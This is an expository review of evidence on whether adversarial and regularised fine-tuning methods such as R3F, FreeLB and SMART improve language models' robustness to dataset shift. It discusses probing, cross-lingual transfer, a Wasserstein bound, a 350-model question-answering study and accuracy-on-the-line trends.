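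Aghajanyan and colleagues compared R3F and R4F with a stronger version of ordinary fine-tuning that used longer training and a corrected optimiser. They ran each method ten times per task on RoBERTa-large. R3F's median was higher than the baseline's on MNLI (91.1% against 90.8%) and CoLA (70.6 against 68.4), but lower on SST-2 (96.2% against 96.9%). R4F's median was lower than the baseline's on both MNLI and SST-2. Aghajanyan and colleagues describe the improvement as unanimous, which these medians contradict.

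GLUE mostly tests ID performance, so these results are good evidence that the methods often improve it. They can't show whether OOD performance rises by more than the baseline trend predicts.

### Representational collapse

The case for R3F rests on a different idea, that fine-tuning destroys useful features. A model fine-tuned to sort film reviews into positive and negative needs only that distinction, so training may erase much of what it learned about language in pre-training. Aghajanyan and colleagues designed R3F to prevent this loss, called representational collapse. It resembles catastrophic forgetting, where a network that learns a new task loses its ability at an earlier one, but it concerns how useful the representations are across many tasks.

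Aghajanyan and colleagues used probes to measure how much information a model's representations lose during fine-tuning. They froze the fine-tuned network and trained a single linear layer on its output to perform another task. If this simple classifier does well, the network must still provide the information that the task needs in an accessible form. The distance between the representations before and after fine-tuning would be a poor measure, because adding the same constant to every representation moves them all without destroying any information.

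They ran three experiments with these probes:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 and trained probes for six other GLUE tasks. Either R3F or R4F gave the best result on every task. SMART came behind them, and ordinary fine-tuning was the worst.
2. They fine-tuned a model on SST-2 and then on three further tasks in turn: QNLI (does a passage answer a question?), QQP (are two questions duplicates?) and RTE. After each stage they probed the model on SST-2. Performance fell with ordinary fine-tuning and varied much less with their methods.
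3. They took a model through the same four tasks three times over, each time probing the task that came next. R4F retained features better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Features that SST-2 doesn't require may be needed for text from other sources, so retaining them could plausibly improve OOD performance. But each probe was trained on labelled examples from the task it was tested on. A direct test of dataset shift would keep the task and the trained classifier fixed and change only the source of the text. Aghajanyan and colleagues also conclude that collapse explains why ordinary fine-tuning performs worse. In their experiments, R3F and R4F were often associated with both better features and better scores, but an experiment that varied collapse alone would provide stronger evidence.

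Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, proposed a rival method, REPINA. R3F restrains the representations only indirectly, through the output. REPINA penalises the loss of pre-trained representations themselves:

F = L + λ · min over φ of Σ ‖ f_pre(x) − φ( f_fin(x) ) ‖²

Here f_pre and f_fin are the representations before and after fine-tuning, and φ is a function used to reconstruct the first from the second. If φ returns its input unchanged, the representations have to stay the same. If φ is a small neural network, they may shift or stretch as long as the network can recover the originals.

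Razdaibiedina and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks with BERT-large, using the same kind of improved baseline as Aghajanyan and colleagues. R3F scored higher than this baseline on six tasks, lower on five and the same on two. Its average gain was 1.4 points, but only about 0.2 points without SciTail, a task on which the baseline scored 71.6% and most other methods about 94%. Training with random noise of the same size as R3F's added to the inputs, but no penalty on changes in output, beat R3F on 11 of the 13 tasks.

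One of the two versions of REPINA scored highest on ten of the 13 tasks, and Razdaibiedina and colleagues report that it also resisted collapse best when they repeated the probing experiments. They had an interest in promoting their own method, and they used the same learning rate for every method instead of tuning it for each. Even so, their results support the idea that preserving pre-trained features helps, but cast doubt on whether R3F is a good way to preserve them. The 13 scores, like those on GLUE, are for ID data.

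### Transfer from English to other languages

Aghajanyan and colleagues' most direct test of shift used XNLI, a version of the MNLI task in 15 languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on English examples and tested it on all 15 without further training. They expected that staying close to the pre-trained representations would matter especially here, since a model that moves away from them while training on English might perform worse in other languages.

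The table shows their accuracies, averaged over five runs. The average for the 14 non-English languages was calculated from their results. InfoXLM is a model whose developers changed the pre-training rather than the fine-tuning.

| Model | English | Other 14 languages | All 15 | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 85.8 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 66.5 |
| XLM-R Large | 89.1 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 73.9 |
| XLM-R Large with R3F | 89.4 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 72.6 |
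| XLM-R Large with R4F | 89.6 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 72.7 |
| InfoXLM | 89.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

Both methods show positive relative robustness, since they improved the average for the other languages. R3F added 0.3 points in English and 0.4 in the other languages, and R4F added 0.5 in both. However, the results give no sign of effective robustness. A line through the Base and Large models on logit axes predicts 80.8% for R3F and 81.1% for R4F on the other languages, slightly more than they achieved, though two models make a very crude baseline trend. InfoXLM had nearly the same English score as R4F and the same average for the other languages.

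The results for individual languages don't support the drift explanation very well either. R4F beat ordinary fine-tuning in 14 of the 15 languages, and R3F did so in 11. Scores in Swahili, where XLM-R was already weak, fell by more than a point under both methods, although a model that kept more of its pre-trained knowledge should have kept it there. Scores in Thai and Russian rose by about a point. The simplest explanation is that R3F and R4F produced a slightly better classifier, which slightly improved scores in most languages.

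### Unfamiliar genres

GLUE contains one test of natural shift, the "mismatched" test set of MNLI, which comes from genres of writing and speech that are not in MNLI's training data. MNLI also has a "matched" test set from the same genres as the training data. The papers on FreeLB and SMART report scores on both.

| Model and method | Matched genres | Other genres |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, FreeLB, test set | 84.6 → 85.7 (+1.1) | 83.4 → 84.6 (+1.2) |
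| RoBERTa-large ensemble, FreeLB, test set | 90.8 → 91.1 (+0.3) | 90.2 → 90.7 (+0.5) |
| BERT-base, SMART, development set | 84.5 → 85.6 (+1.1) | 84.4 → 86.0 (+1.6) |

Switching from BERT-base to BERT-large with ordinary fine-tuning adds 2.1 points on the matched test set and 2.5 on the test set from other genres, or about 1.2 points on other genres for each matched point. At that rate, the gains on other genres should have been about 1.3, 0.4 and 1.3 points. SMART's gain is 0.3 points larger than predicted, but this difference is too small to support a conclusion, because each set has about 10,000 examples, which gives a single score a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points.

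Jiang and colleagues' own results weaken their conclusion that SMART alleviates domain shift. They see it as stronger evidence that SMART did better on the unfamiliar genres than on the matched ones. With RoBERTa-large, SMART scored higher on the unfamiliar genres in the development sets (91.3% against 91.1%) but lower in the test sets (90.8% against 91.0%). Ordinary BERT-base scored only 0.1 points lower on the unfamiliar genres in development, so there was hardly any effect of shift to alleviate.

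### SMART's experiments on adaptation and adversarial examples

Jiang and colleagues also report experiments that they call domain adaptation. They compared MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several GLUE tasks at once, with a version of MT-DNN trained using SMART. They then trained both models on varying shares of the training examples from each of two new datasets, SNLI and SciTail. SNLI has the same three-way task as MNLI. In SciTail, the model decides whether a sentence supports a statement derived from a school science question.

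| Dataset and number of training examples | BERT | MT-DNN | MT-DNN with SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 549 | 52.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| SNLI, 5,493 | 78.1% | 85.2% | 86.0% |
| SciTail, 23 | 51.2% | 81.9% | 82.3% |
| SciTail, 235 | 82.2% | 88.3% | 88.6% |

With 23 examples from SciTail, training on several tasks added more than 30 points, and SMART added 0.4. The comparison is imperfect because limited computing power restricted the SMART version to five GLUE tasks, while MT-DNN used more. The experiment also measures how quickly a model adapts, since every model trained on examples from the dataset used to test it. With the full SciTail training set and no multi-task training, SMART raised BERT-base's test accuracy from 92.0% to 93.2%, an in-distribution gain.

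The gains were larger on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of examples that people wrote in three rounds to fool a model. When RoBERTa-large was trained on ANLI alone, SMART raised its test accuracy from 51.9% to 56.9%. (Jiang and colleagues report a gain of 5.2 points, but they subtracted a test score from a development score.) With three other datasets added to the training data, SMART raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. That gain came entirely from the second and third rounds, while accuracy on the first fell from 73.8% to 72.4%.

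People wrote ANLI's adversarial examples as ordinary sentences, which are hard because of their meaning. SMART trains on tiny changes to embeddings, so its gain on ANLI is notable. However, the gain doesn't show robustness to shift, because the training data included ANLI examples from the same three rounds. The baseline scores also come from an earlier paper, so differences in the training set-up may account for part of the gain.

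### A theorem on small shifts

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, give the case a mathematical basis. They treat each source of data as a probability distribution over inputs and measure how far apart two sources are with the Wasserstein distance:

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over pairings of E[ ‖u − v‖^p ] )^(1/p)

A pairing matches inputs u from P with inputs v from Q, and the distance comes from the cheapest way to move one distribution onto the other. For p = 2 it is a kind of average distance. For p = ∞ it is the furthest that any input has to move. The Wasserstein ball of radius r around the training distribution P₀ contains every distribution within that distance:

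B(P₀, r) = { P : W_p(P₀, P) ≤ r }

With p = ∞, the ball contains every distribution obtained by changing each coordinate of inputs from P₀ by at most r. The worst average loss over the ball therefore equals the average loss when an adversary perturbs each input separately within r. This equality connects adversarial training with dataset shift, because stability under small perturbations is equivalent to good performance on nearby distributions.

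Let f(x) be the model's expected loss on input x. Yi and colleagues call a model input-robust if

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of | f(x + δ) − f(x) | ] ≤ ε

Suppose this holds on the n training examples for perturbations of up to 2r in each coordinate. Their first theorem then gives, with probability at least 1 − θ,

| worst loss over the ball − training loss | ≤ ε + M · √( [ (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · ln 2 + 2 ln(1/θ) ] / n )

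M is the largest possible loss and d is the number of input coordinates. D is the largest total difference, summed over coordinates, between any two inputs. The first term, ε, falls as the model becomes more stable. The second term reflects how well n examples represent the whole distribution. Another theorem covers p = 2, but it needs stability over a larger radius, 2r/ε.

For these two theorems, Yi and colleagues assume that:

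- the training examples are independent draws from P₀;
- the inputs lie in a bounded region, and the loss lies between 0 and M;
- the loss is continuous and differentiable;
- the same input has the same probability of each label in every distribution.

Yi and colleagues also show that adversarial training can produce such a model. The worst loss over the ball is then at most 3ε₀ plus terms that shrink as the number of updates and examples grows, where ε₀ is the lowest adversarial training loss that any setting of the parameters can achieve. This result needs the further assumptions that the gradients are bounded, change smoothly and vanish only where the adversarial training loss is at its global minimum. The loss must also be strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction, so that the search for the worst case has a single peak. Yi and colleagues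 consider strong concavity reasonable for small perturbations, but an ordinary logistic model violates it because its loss curves upwards as the input moves.

The bound gives no useful guarantee for text. An input of 128 word pieces with 768 numbers each has 98,304 coordinates. Even if the exponent were 1, its smallest possible value, the square root would be about 1.4 for a training set the size of SST-2, and the bound would exceed M, the largest possible loss. The actual exponent is far larger, because r² is in the denominator and the perturbations are tiny. Yi and colleagues also note that the theorems don't apply to distributions far from the training data, such as cartoons for a model trained on photographs. The theorem therefore gives a reason why stability might help with small shifts, but doesn't establish how much it helps in practice.

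### Corrupted images and new sources of text

Yi and colleagues used synthetic shift in their image experiments. They trained ResNet34, a standard image classifier, and tested it on copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption. They trained two versions adversarially, one with a limit on the length of the whole perturbation and the other with a limit on the change in each pixel value.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Adversarial, length limit | Adversarial, pixel limit |
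|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 57.8% | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| ImageNet, clean | 74.0% | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 15.0% | 36.3% | 33.4% |

These gains are large, and clean accuracy fell little or not at all, except with the pixel limit on ImageNet. However, the gains depend on the type of corruption. On CIFAR-10, training with the pixel limit raised accuracy under random noise from 35% to 80%, but the same model was only 41% accurate in fog, compared with 67% for the ordinary model. Using larger perturbations in training improved accuracy on the corrupted images up to a point, then reduced it.

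The text experiments used natural shifts. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with adversarial perturbations of the embeddings, training on the final perturbation as PGD does. They then tested it on text from other sources. One shift was between SST-2, which contains short comments by film critics, and IMDb, which contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. For MNLI, they trained on telephone conversations and tested on letters and face-to-face conversations.

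| Training data | Test data | Ordinary | Adversarial, length limit | Adversarial, coordinate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 (ID) | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 90.1% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| IMDb | IMDb (ID) | 94.4% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 87.0% | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Telephone | Telephone (ID) | 83.0% | 83.2% | 82.9% |
| Telephone | Letters | 82.5% | 83.8% | 84.1% |
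| Telephone | Face-to-face | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The proponents' best evidence is that OOD accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.0 points while ID accuracy changed by at most half a point. A model trained on SST-2 with the length limit had the same ID accuracy as the ordinary model and scored 1.4 points higher on IMDb. Such a gain suggests positive effective robustness as well as positive relative robustness.

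The results on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, were less consistent. Yi and colleagues trained on captions or news from one source and tested on another source of the same kind, which gave four comparisons. The correlation with human ratings rose in two comparisons with the length limit and in three with the coordinate limit, and the changes ranged from −1.0 to +5.6 points. Yi and colleagues judge success partly by whether the gap between ID and OOD scores narrows, which sometimes makes the method look better than it is. For a model trained on video captions and tested on image captions, the length limit narrowed the gap from 14.4 to 13.8 points, but only because the ID score fell by more than the OOD score. The ID correlations, between 96 and 99, are surprisingly high for BERT-base, which reaches about 89 on the full STS-B development set in Jiang and colleagues'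 tests. If some of the ID test sentences were also in the training data, these gaps would mean little.

Yi and colleagues report one score per condition, with no spread over repeated runs, and they fitted no baseline trend. A gain of one or two points could partly reflect chance or the choice of settings. The theorem doesn't explain the gains either, because the difference between a critic's comment and a full-length IMDb review is much larger than a slight perturbation.

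## The case that they do not help: a test on 350 question answering models

Yi and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning improved accuracy on text from new sources, but had no baseline trend to compare those gains with. Awadalla and colleagues fitted such a trend for question answering in 2022 and compared it with models they had fine-tuned with R3F and FreeLB. Neither method made the models noticeably more robust than the trend predicts.

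### Models and test sets

The study covers more than 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Some are encoder-only models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process a whole text at once and produce a representation of each word. Others are decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which generate text one word piece at a time. The rest are encoder-decoder models such as T5, which process the input with one part of the network and generate text with another.

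Awadalla and colleagues used Devlin and colleagues' procedure for ordinary fine-tuning, with two passes through SQuAD's training set. Many of the other models learned the task differently. Some wrote out the answer instead of marking it in the passage, some were trained with nearly all their pre-trained parameters fixed, and some were trained on few SQuAD examples or none.

The ID score comes from SQuAD's 10,570 development questions. Of the 15 OOD datasets, four are the test sets of Miller and colleagues, and the other 11 come from MRQA, a 2019 shared task on generalisation in reading comprehension.

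| Dataset | Source | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| New-Wiki | Wikipedia | 7,938 |
| NYT | *New York Times* articles | 10,065 |
| Reddit | Reddit posts | 9,803 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 9,885 |
| NaturalQuestions | Google search questions with Wikipedia passages | 12,836 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,904 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 1,503 |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | 4,212 |
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* questions with Google search results | 16,980 |
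| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with Bing search results | 7,785 |
| DuoRC | Film plots from IMDb and Wikipedia | 1,501 |
| RACE | English exams from China | 674 |
| TextbookQA | Middle school science textbooks | 1,503 |
| BioASQ | Medical articles | 1,504 |
| RelationExtraction | Samples generated from a knowledge base | 2,948 |

All 15 are natural shifts, but they are not all of the same kind. The Amazon questions differ from SQuAD mainly in the text they are about, while DROP, like SQuAD, uses Wikipedia but has questions that require reasoning steps such as arithmetic. A method that helps only with unfamiliar vocabulary might therefore improve scores on Amazon but not on DROP.

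The description implies that the average OOD score weights each dataset equally. If so, the 674 questions from RACE count as much as the 16,980 from SearchQA. This prevents the largest datasets from dominating the result, but it also makes the average depend on several small test sets, where a single model's score is much less certain.

### How stable the baseline trend is

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary models of different kinds share a trend. Otherwise a method could seem robust because the researchers happened to apply it to an unusual model.

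Encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models were equally robust when trained to mark the answer in the passage. Among BERT and GPT-2 models, effective robustness was not strongly related to the number of parameters. The comparison of architectures isn't perfectly controlled, because the models were pre-trained on different text, which could mask a difference between architectures.

Like R3F and FreeLB, methods that train only a small share of the parameters did not visibly move models off the trend. These include adapters, which are small layers added to a frozen network, and LoRA, which learns a compact correction to the existing weights. Earlier research had suggested that freezing most of a model might make it more robust, but Awadalla and colleagues found no noticeable difference in robustness between such models and fully fine-tuned ones.

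The study did find models well above the trend, mainly ones given few or no SQuAD examples, so tests on the 15 datasets can detect effective robustness when the effect is large. If every model had landed on the line, the results would be much weaker evidence against R3F and FreeLB.

### The settings for R3F and FreeLB

Awadalla and colleagues applied both methods to encoder-only models, with one group of settings for each. The learning rate in the table controls the size of each parameter update.

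| | Ordinary fine-tuning | R3F | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.000005 |
| Passes through the training data | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Change in learning rate over time | Linear decay | Polynomial decay | Linear decay |
| Embedding perturbation | None | Normal noise of size 0.00001 | 2 ascent steps of 0.1, with a limit of 0.6 |
| Penalty weight λ | None | 1.0 | None |

The R3F models also had a weight decay of 0.01, which pulls parameters slightly towards zero, and a warm-up period in which the learning rate rises from a low value. Aghajanyan and colleagues used the same noise size in all their experiments, and λ = 1.0 is within the range they used on GLUE. The test therefore used R3F much as its developers did, though on a different task.

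Awadalla and colleagues adapted the official R3F code for span prediction. If the adapted version still uses different dropout masks for the clean and noisy passes, the experiment probably tests consistency under dropout more than stability under embedding noise. The result would still apply to R3F as people use it.

FreeLB's perturbation settings also fall within the ranges that Zhu and colleagues used on most GLUE tasks, with the limit on perturbation length at the top of its range. In the published algorithm, a limit of 0.6 gives a random starting perturbation with a length of about 0.35. The model trains with this perturbation. The algorithm then adds a step of 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss, and the model trains for the last time with a perturbation length of about 0.36. Half of the training copies therefore contain only random noise, the other half contain noise plus one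 such step, and the perturbation stays well below the limit.

FreeLB's learning rate was a sixth of the rate for ordinary fine-tuning, although both kinds of model made two passes through the data. The comparison therefore changes both the training method and the learning rate. A smaller learning rate could leave a model less well fitted to SQuAD, which would lower its ID score and probably its OOD score as well. Comparing the model with the trend line corrects for this if the smaller rate only moves the model along the line, but it can't separate FreeLB's effect on robustness from that of the learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.000005 would have provided the missing comparison.

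The experiment doesn't include SMART or R4F. SMART has a penalty like R3F's, so the R3F result is some evidence about SMART, but it can't show that SMART's worst-case search and proximal term have no effect.

### Both methods lie on the trend

Awadalla and colleagues conclude that R3F and FreeLB "do not exhibit noticeable robustness improvements". Models fine-tuned with these methods follow the same relationship between SQuAD performance and average OOD performance as models fine-tuned without them, so their effective robustness, ρ, is close to zero.

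The paper shows this result only in a plot. It gives no F1 scores for the R3F and FreeLB models, no distances from the line and no count of the models that used each method. Awadalla and colleagues write in their abstract that these methods brought "no significant robustness improvements", but they report no statistical test for the comparison. "No visible improvement" would describe the evidence more precisely.

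A model's position on the trend doesn't show whether its relative robustness, τ, was positive, because its ID and OOD scores could have risen together, stayed the same or fallen together. Distinguishing these cases requires the scores of the same pre-trained model after ordinary fine-tuning and after FreeLB.

Awadalla released a model on Hugging Face, *bert-base-cased-finetuned-squad-r3f*, that appears from its name to be BERT-base fine-tuned with R3F. The files include the model's parameters and predicted answers, but no model card or file of scores. Anyone with the 15 datasets could run this model beside an ordinary BERT-base model and calculate τ. One pair of models wouldn't be enough to answer the question, but it would show the size and direction of the change, which the plot alone does not.

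### Datasets that depart from the average

Awadalla and colleagues also plotted each of the 15 datasets separately. Most showed roughly the same pattern as the average, but three did not, and each of these affects what one can conclude about a fine-tuning method from the average.

All models scored nearly as well on New-Wiki as on SQuAD, so there is almost no drop for R3F or FreeLB to prevent. New-Wiki is one of the 15 datasets in the average, so it slightly dilutes any improvement on the other 14. A method that added 1.5 points on each of those 14 and nothing on New-Wiki would raise the average by 1.4 points.

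Among fine-tuned models, a better SQuAD score comes with a smaller improvement on SearchQA than on most other datasets. A fine-tuning method that raises the SQuAD score should therefore help less on SearchQA, even if it works as intended. A method that improved SearchQA substantially without raising the SQuAD score would be easier to recognise as robust, because ordinary progress on SQuAD would not explain the gain.

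F1 on DROP rises slowly with F1 on SQuAD until models reach about 70 F1 on SQuAD, and much faster after that. A single straight line fitted to all the models would therefore mispredict some of their DROP scores. This is mainly a problem when comparing models trained on a few examples with models trained on all of SQuAD. It should matter less for R3F and FreeLB, which were trained on the full set and are best compared with other fully fine-tuned models.

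DROP also shows that some failures under dataset shift have little to do with unstable outputs. A model that has learned to copy a span from a passage may be unable to do the arithmetic a DROP question requires, and keeping its output stable under small changes to the embeddings won't teach it arithmetic. Awadalla and colleagues mention earlier research in which arithmetic programs improved a model's performance on DROP, but they left such specialised components out of their test.

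The average could also hide different effects on different datasets. A gain of 3 points on Amazon with no change elsewhere would raise the average by only 0.2 points, and a gain of 2 points on seven datasets could disappear if the method lost 2 points on seven others. The paper includes all 15 plots but doesn't discuss how R3F or FreeLB compares with ordinary fine-tuning on any individual dataset. The stated finding is about their average effect, so it doesn't rule out an effect on a particular shift.

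### Six runs of RoBERTa-large

Fine-tuning the same model twice can give different results, because the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new output layer are random. The study usually has only one run of each fully fine-tuned model, so a model could fall above or below the trend by chance.

Awadalla and colleagues tested whether chance in training affects robustness by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large six times with different data orders and output layers. They describe the differences between runs in average effective robustness over the 15 datasets as negligible, so chance in training is unlikely to account for large differences between ordinary models.

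The six runs in this check all used ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, so they don't show how much results vary with R3F or FreeLB. The random perturbations in both methods could increase or reduce the variation between runs. Smaller encoders might also behave differently. Still, a consistent gain of several points would probably have been visible, especially if it appeared in more than one model.

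### Which limits could hide a real gain

The study's most important limitation is that it doesn't report the smallest effect it could detect. Yi and colleagues found gains of 1.1 to 2.0 points on sentiment and MNLI, with little change in ID accuracy. A gain of this size would be useful, but it could easily be missed on a plot of several hundred models.

A judgement that there was no "noticeable" improvement is compatible with a real gain of one or two points, because a gain that small could be hard to see on a plot. Suppose FreeLB raised a model's average OOD score from 60 to 61.4 without changing its SQuAD score. On a logit axis from 20 to 90 (limits invented for this example), the point would move up by about 1.6% of the axis. On a plot 7 centimetres high, that would be just over a millimetre, about the size of a marker.

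The number of test questions is less of a problem. Scores on individual datasets can be uncertain, particularly on RACE, where the 95% margin of error for a single model could be nearly 4 points. But the margin for an equal average over the 15 datasets would be about 0.5 points, even if every answer scored either 0 or 100, the largest possible spread. The SQuAD score used to calculate the expected OOD score adds some uncertainty, but the datasets are large enough to detect a two-point gain if nothing else varies.

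The spread of ordinary models around the trend could be a greater obstacle. If their distances from the line had a standard deviation of 1 point and a method were tested on six models, the average distance for those six would have a standard error of 1/√6, or about 0.4 points. An average gain below about 0.8 points would then be hard to distinguish from zero. The same calculation with the study's actual numbers would show which gains the study can rule out.

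A paired comparison would be more sensitive to small effects. Each R3F or FreeLB model has an ordinary counterpart with the same pre-training, and subtracting the counterpart's ρ would remove any deviation they share. For example, if RoBERTa-large usually lies a point above the line, that point would appear in both values and cancel out. Repeated runs of each pair would then show how much of the remaining difference comes from chance. The paper gives only the general pattern, which is evidence against a large effect but leaves small ones uncertain.

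Testing only one group of settings could also hide a real gain. Zhu and colleagues tuned FreeLB separately for each GLUE task, while Awadalla and colleagues report one choice of step size, perturbation limit and number of steps for SQuAD. More uphill steps or a different perturbation size might work better for question answering, and R3F might need a larger penalty weight. The settings were reasonable by the standards of the original experiments, so the result is good evidence of how the methods perform without much tuning, but it doesn't show how well they could perform with the best settings.

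Tuning might not remove this problem in practice. Someone who plans to use a SQuAD model on medical articles may have no labelled medical questions for choosing the settings. They would have to choose by performance on SQuAD, and the setting with the best SQuAD score may not be the most robust. A gain that appeared only after tuning on the new source would show that the method can work, but it would have limited value to that user.

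FreeLB's lower learning rate could hide a gain in effective robustness only if it reduced effective robustness by about as much as FreeLB increased it. The two effects could cancel, but there's no particular reason to expect that. A lower SQuAD score by itself wouldn't hide the gain, because the baseline trend accounts for that score. The difference in learning rates is a bigger problem for relative robustness, because undertraining could lower scores on both SQuAD and the shifted datasets and so hide an improvement from FreeLB.

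Most models have only one run, but this is unlikely to hide a large, consistent gain. Random variation between runs should raise some models' scores and lower others, and the six RoBERTa-large runs suggest that it is small. It could still hide a gain of half a point, particularly if only a few models used the method.

The evidence covers only models trained on SQuAD, and the methods might behave differently with another source of training data. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that SQuAD's Wikipedia articles may not be the best basis for a model that has to work across many domains, and suggest repeating the experiment with training data from other sources.

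R3F and FreeLB may also show little benefit on SQuAD because its training set is large, with more than 80,000 examples. If they help mainly by reducing overfitting, as FreeLB's larger gains on small GLUE tasks suggest, they should have less to correct on SQuAD. But FreeLB also improved BERT-base by about a point on MNLI, which has several hundred thousand examples, so a large training set doesn't rule out a gain. Varying the amount of SQuAD training data while keeping the method fixed would test this explanation directly.

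Awadalla and colleagues explain their result differently. They say that earlier work had not tested these methods on question answering, and that the benefits may not carry over to it. This explanation needs some qualification, since Zhu and colleagues also applied FreeLB to commonsense reasoning tasks. Still, choosing a span from a passage differs from assigning one of two or three labels to a sentence. Finding the exact boundaries of an answer may require more information from the text than making a stable positive or negative judgement.

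The study measured question answering, so the task difference can't hide a large gain there. The task difference could explain why a method improves sentiment classification on a new source but leaves question answering models on the trend. Awadalla and colleagues did not test that explanation, which would require using the same fine-tuning methods and the same measure of effective robustness on both kinds of task.

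## Whether higher accuracy on shifted data counts as robustness

Suppose FreeLB raises a sentiment classifier's accuracy on kettle reviews by two points, and the baseline trend predicts exactly that gain from the classifier's higher ID accuracy. Someone who needs to classify kettle reviews now has a better classifier and no reason to care about the trend. A researcher who wants to know whether embedding perturbations protect against dataset shift has no evidence that they do, because the model's general improvement accounts for the whole gain. The user therefore needs relative robustness, τ, which measures the gain in accuracy on the shifted data, while the researcher needs effective robustness, ρ, which measures accuracy beyond what the trend predicts.

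In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) accept both aims but add a condition to the user's. If a method improves OOD performance by improving ID performance, it should be compared with every other way of doing so, such as changing the architecture or training schedule. On MNLI's unfamiliar genres, for example, switching from BERT-base to BERT-large helped about twice as much as adding FreeLB. But a larger model needs more compute every time someone uses it, while FreeLB needs extra compute only during training, so FreeLB could be the better choice even with a ρ of zero.

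### How regular the trend is

Asking whether higher accuracy on shifted data counts as robustness makes sense only if there is a trend between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to measure against. Miller and Taori's group trained more than 3,000 image models and plotted their ID and OOD accuracy on probit axes. R² is the share of the variation in OOD performance that a line fitted to these points explains.

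| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close reproduction | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close reproduction | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, animal photographs | New cameras, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, animal photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

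On a second reproduction of CIFAR-10, changing the model size, the strength of regularisation, the training time or the amount of data moved models along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, followed the same line as neural networks. We should therefore expect models trained with a new form of regularisation to stay on such a line until someone shows otherwise.

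### A Gaussian model of the trend

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple artificial setting. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has d coordinates and, given y, follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x, so it is correct when y(θ·x) is positive.

This quantity is itself normally distributed, with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ. The chance that it is positive gives the ID accuracy:

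acc₁ = Φ( θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the probit is its inverse, so the ID accuracy on a probit axis is z = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ).

Now let the data come from a new source, with

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α stretches or shrinks the difference between the two classes, γ changes the noise, and Δ is a random direction of length 1. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the same formula gives the OOD accuracy on the probit axis:

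z′ = (α/γ) · z + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second is the classifier's distance from that line, and it depends on how far θ happens to point along Δ. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always almost perpendicular. If θ doesn't depend on Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

| z′ − (α/γ) · z | ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / d )

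The paper's simulation uses α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 100,000. With σ = 1, chosen here for simplicity, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has z = 1.28, so the line predicts z′ = 0.90, or 81.5% accuracy on the new source. Under the bound with δ = 0.05, accuracy can differ from that prediction by only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with nearly 4 if there were 100 dimensions.

In this setting, any method that learns a linear classifier from ID data alone, including adversarial training, stays near the line. A classifier can rise above the line only if θ contains some information about Δ. Pre-training on varied text could provide that information, and a fine-tuning method that preserved it might have a positive ρ.

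The result changes if the noise differs between directions. Suppose two features have class means of ±1 and ±0.1 and variances of 1 and 0.01, and the new source adds a variance of 1 to both. The best ID classifier has weights (1, 10). It relies heavily on the second feature, whose class means are close together but which has very little noise in the ID data, and its accuracy falls from 92.1% to 57.8% under the shift. A classifier that uses only the first feature is less accurate on ID data, at 84.1%, but falls only to 76.0% on shifted data, 18 points above the other classifier.

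Adversarial training would help here because a perturbation of length ε lowers a linear model's score by ε‖θ‖, so training against it discourages large weights like the 10 above. Miller and colleagues find that ridge regression, which also penalises large weights, is effective in this kind of setting. In their tests on CIFAR-10 images, adding equal noise in all directions gave an R² of only 0.44, while noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93. A change from film reviews to product reviews may not resemble added noise.

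### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right. If a model with 70% accuracy and one with 80% made their errors independently, the weaker model would be right and the stronger one wrong on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of pairs.

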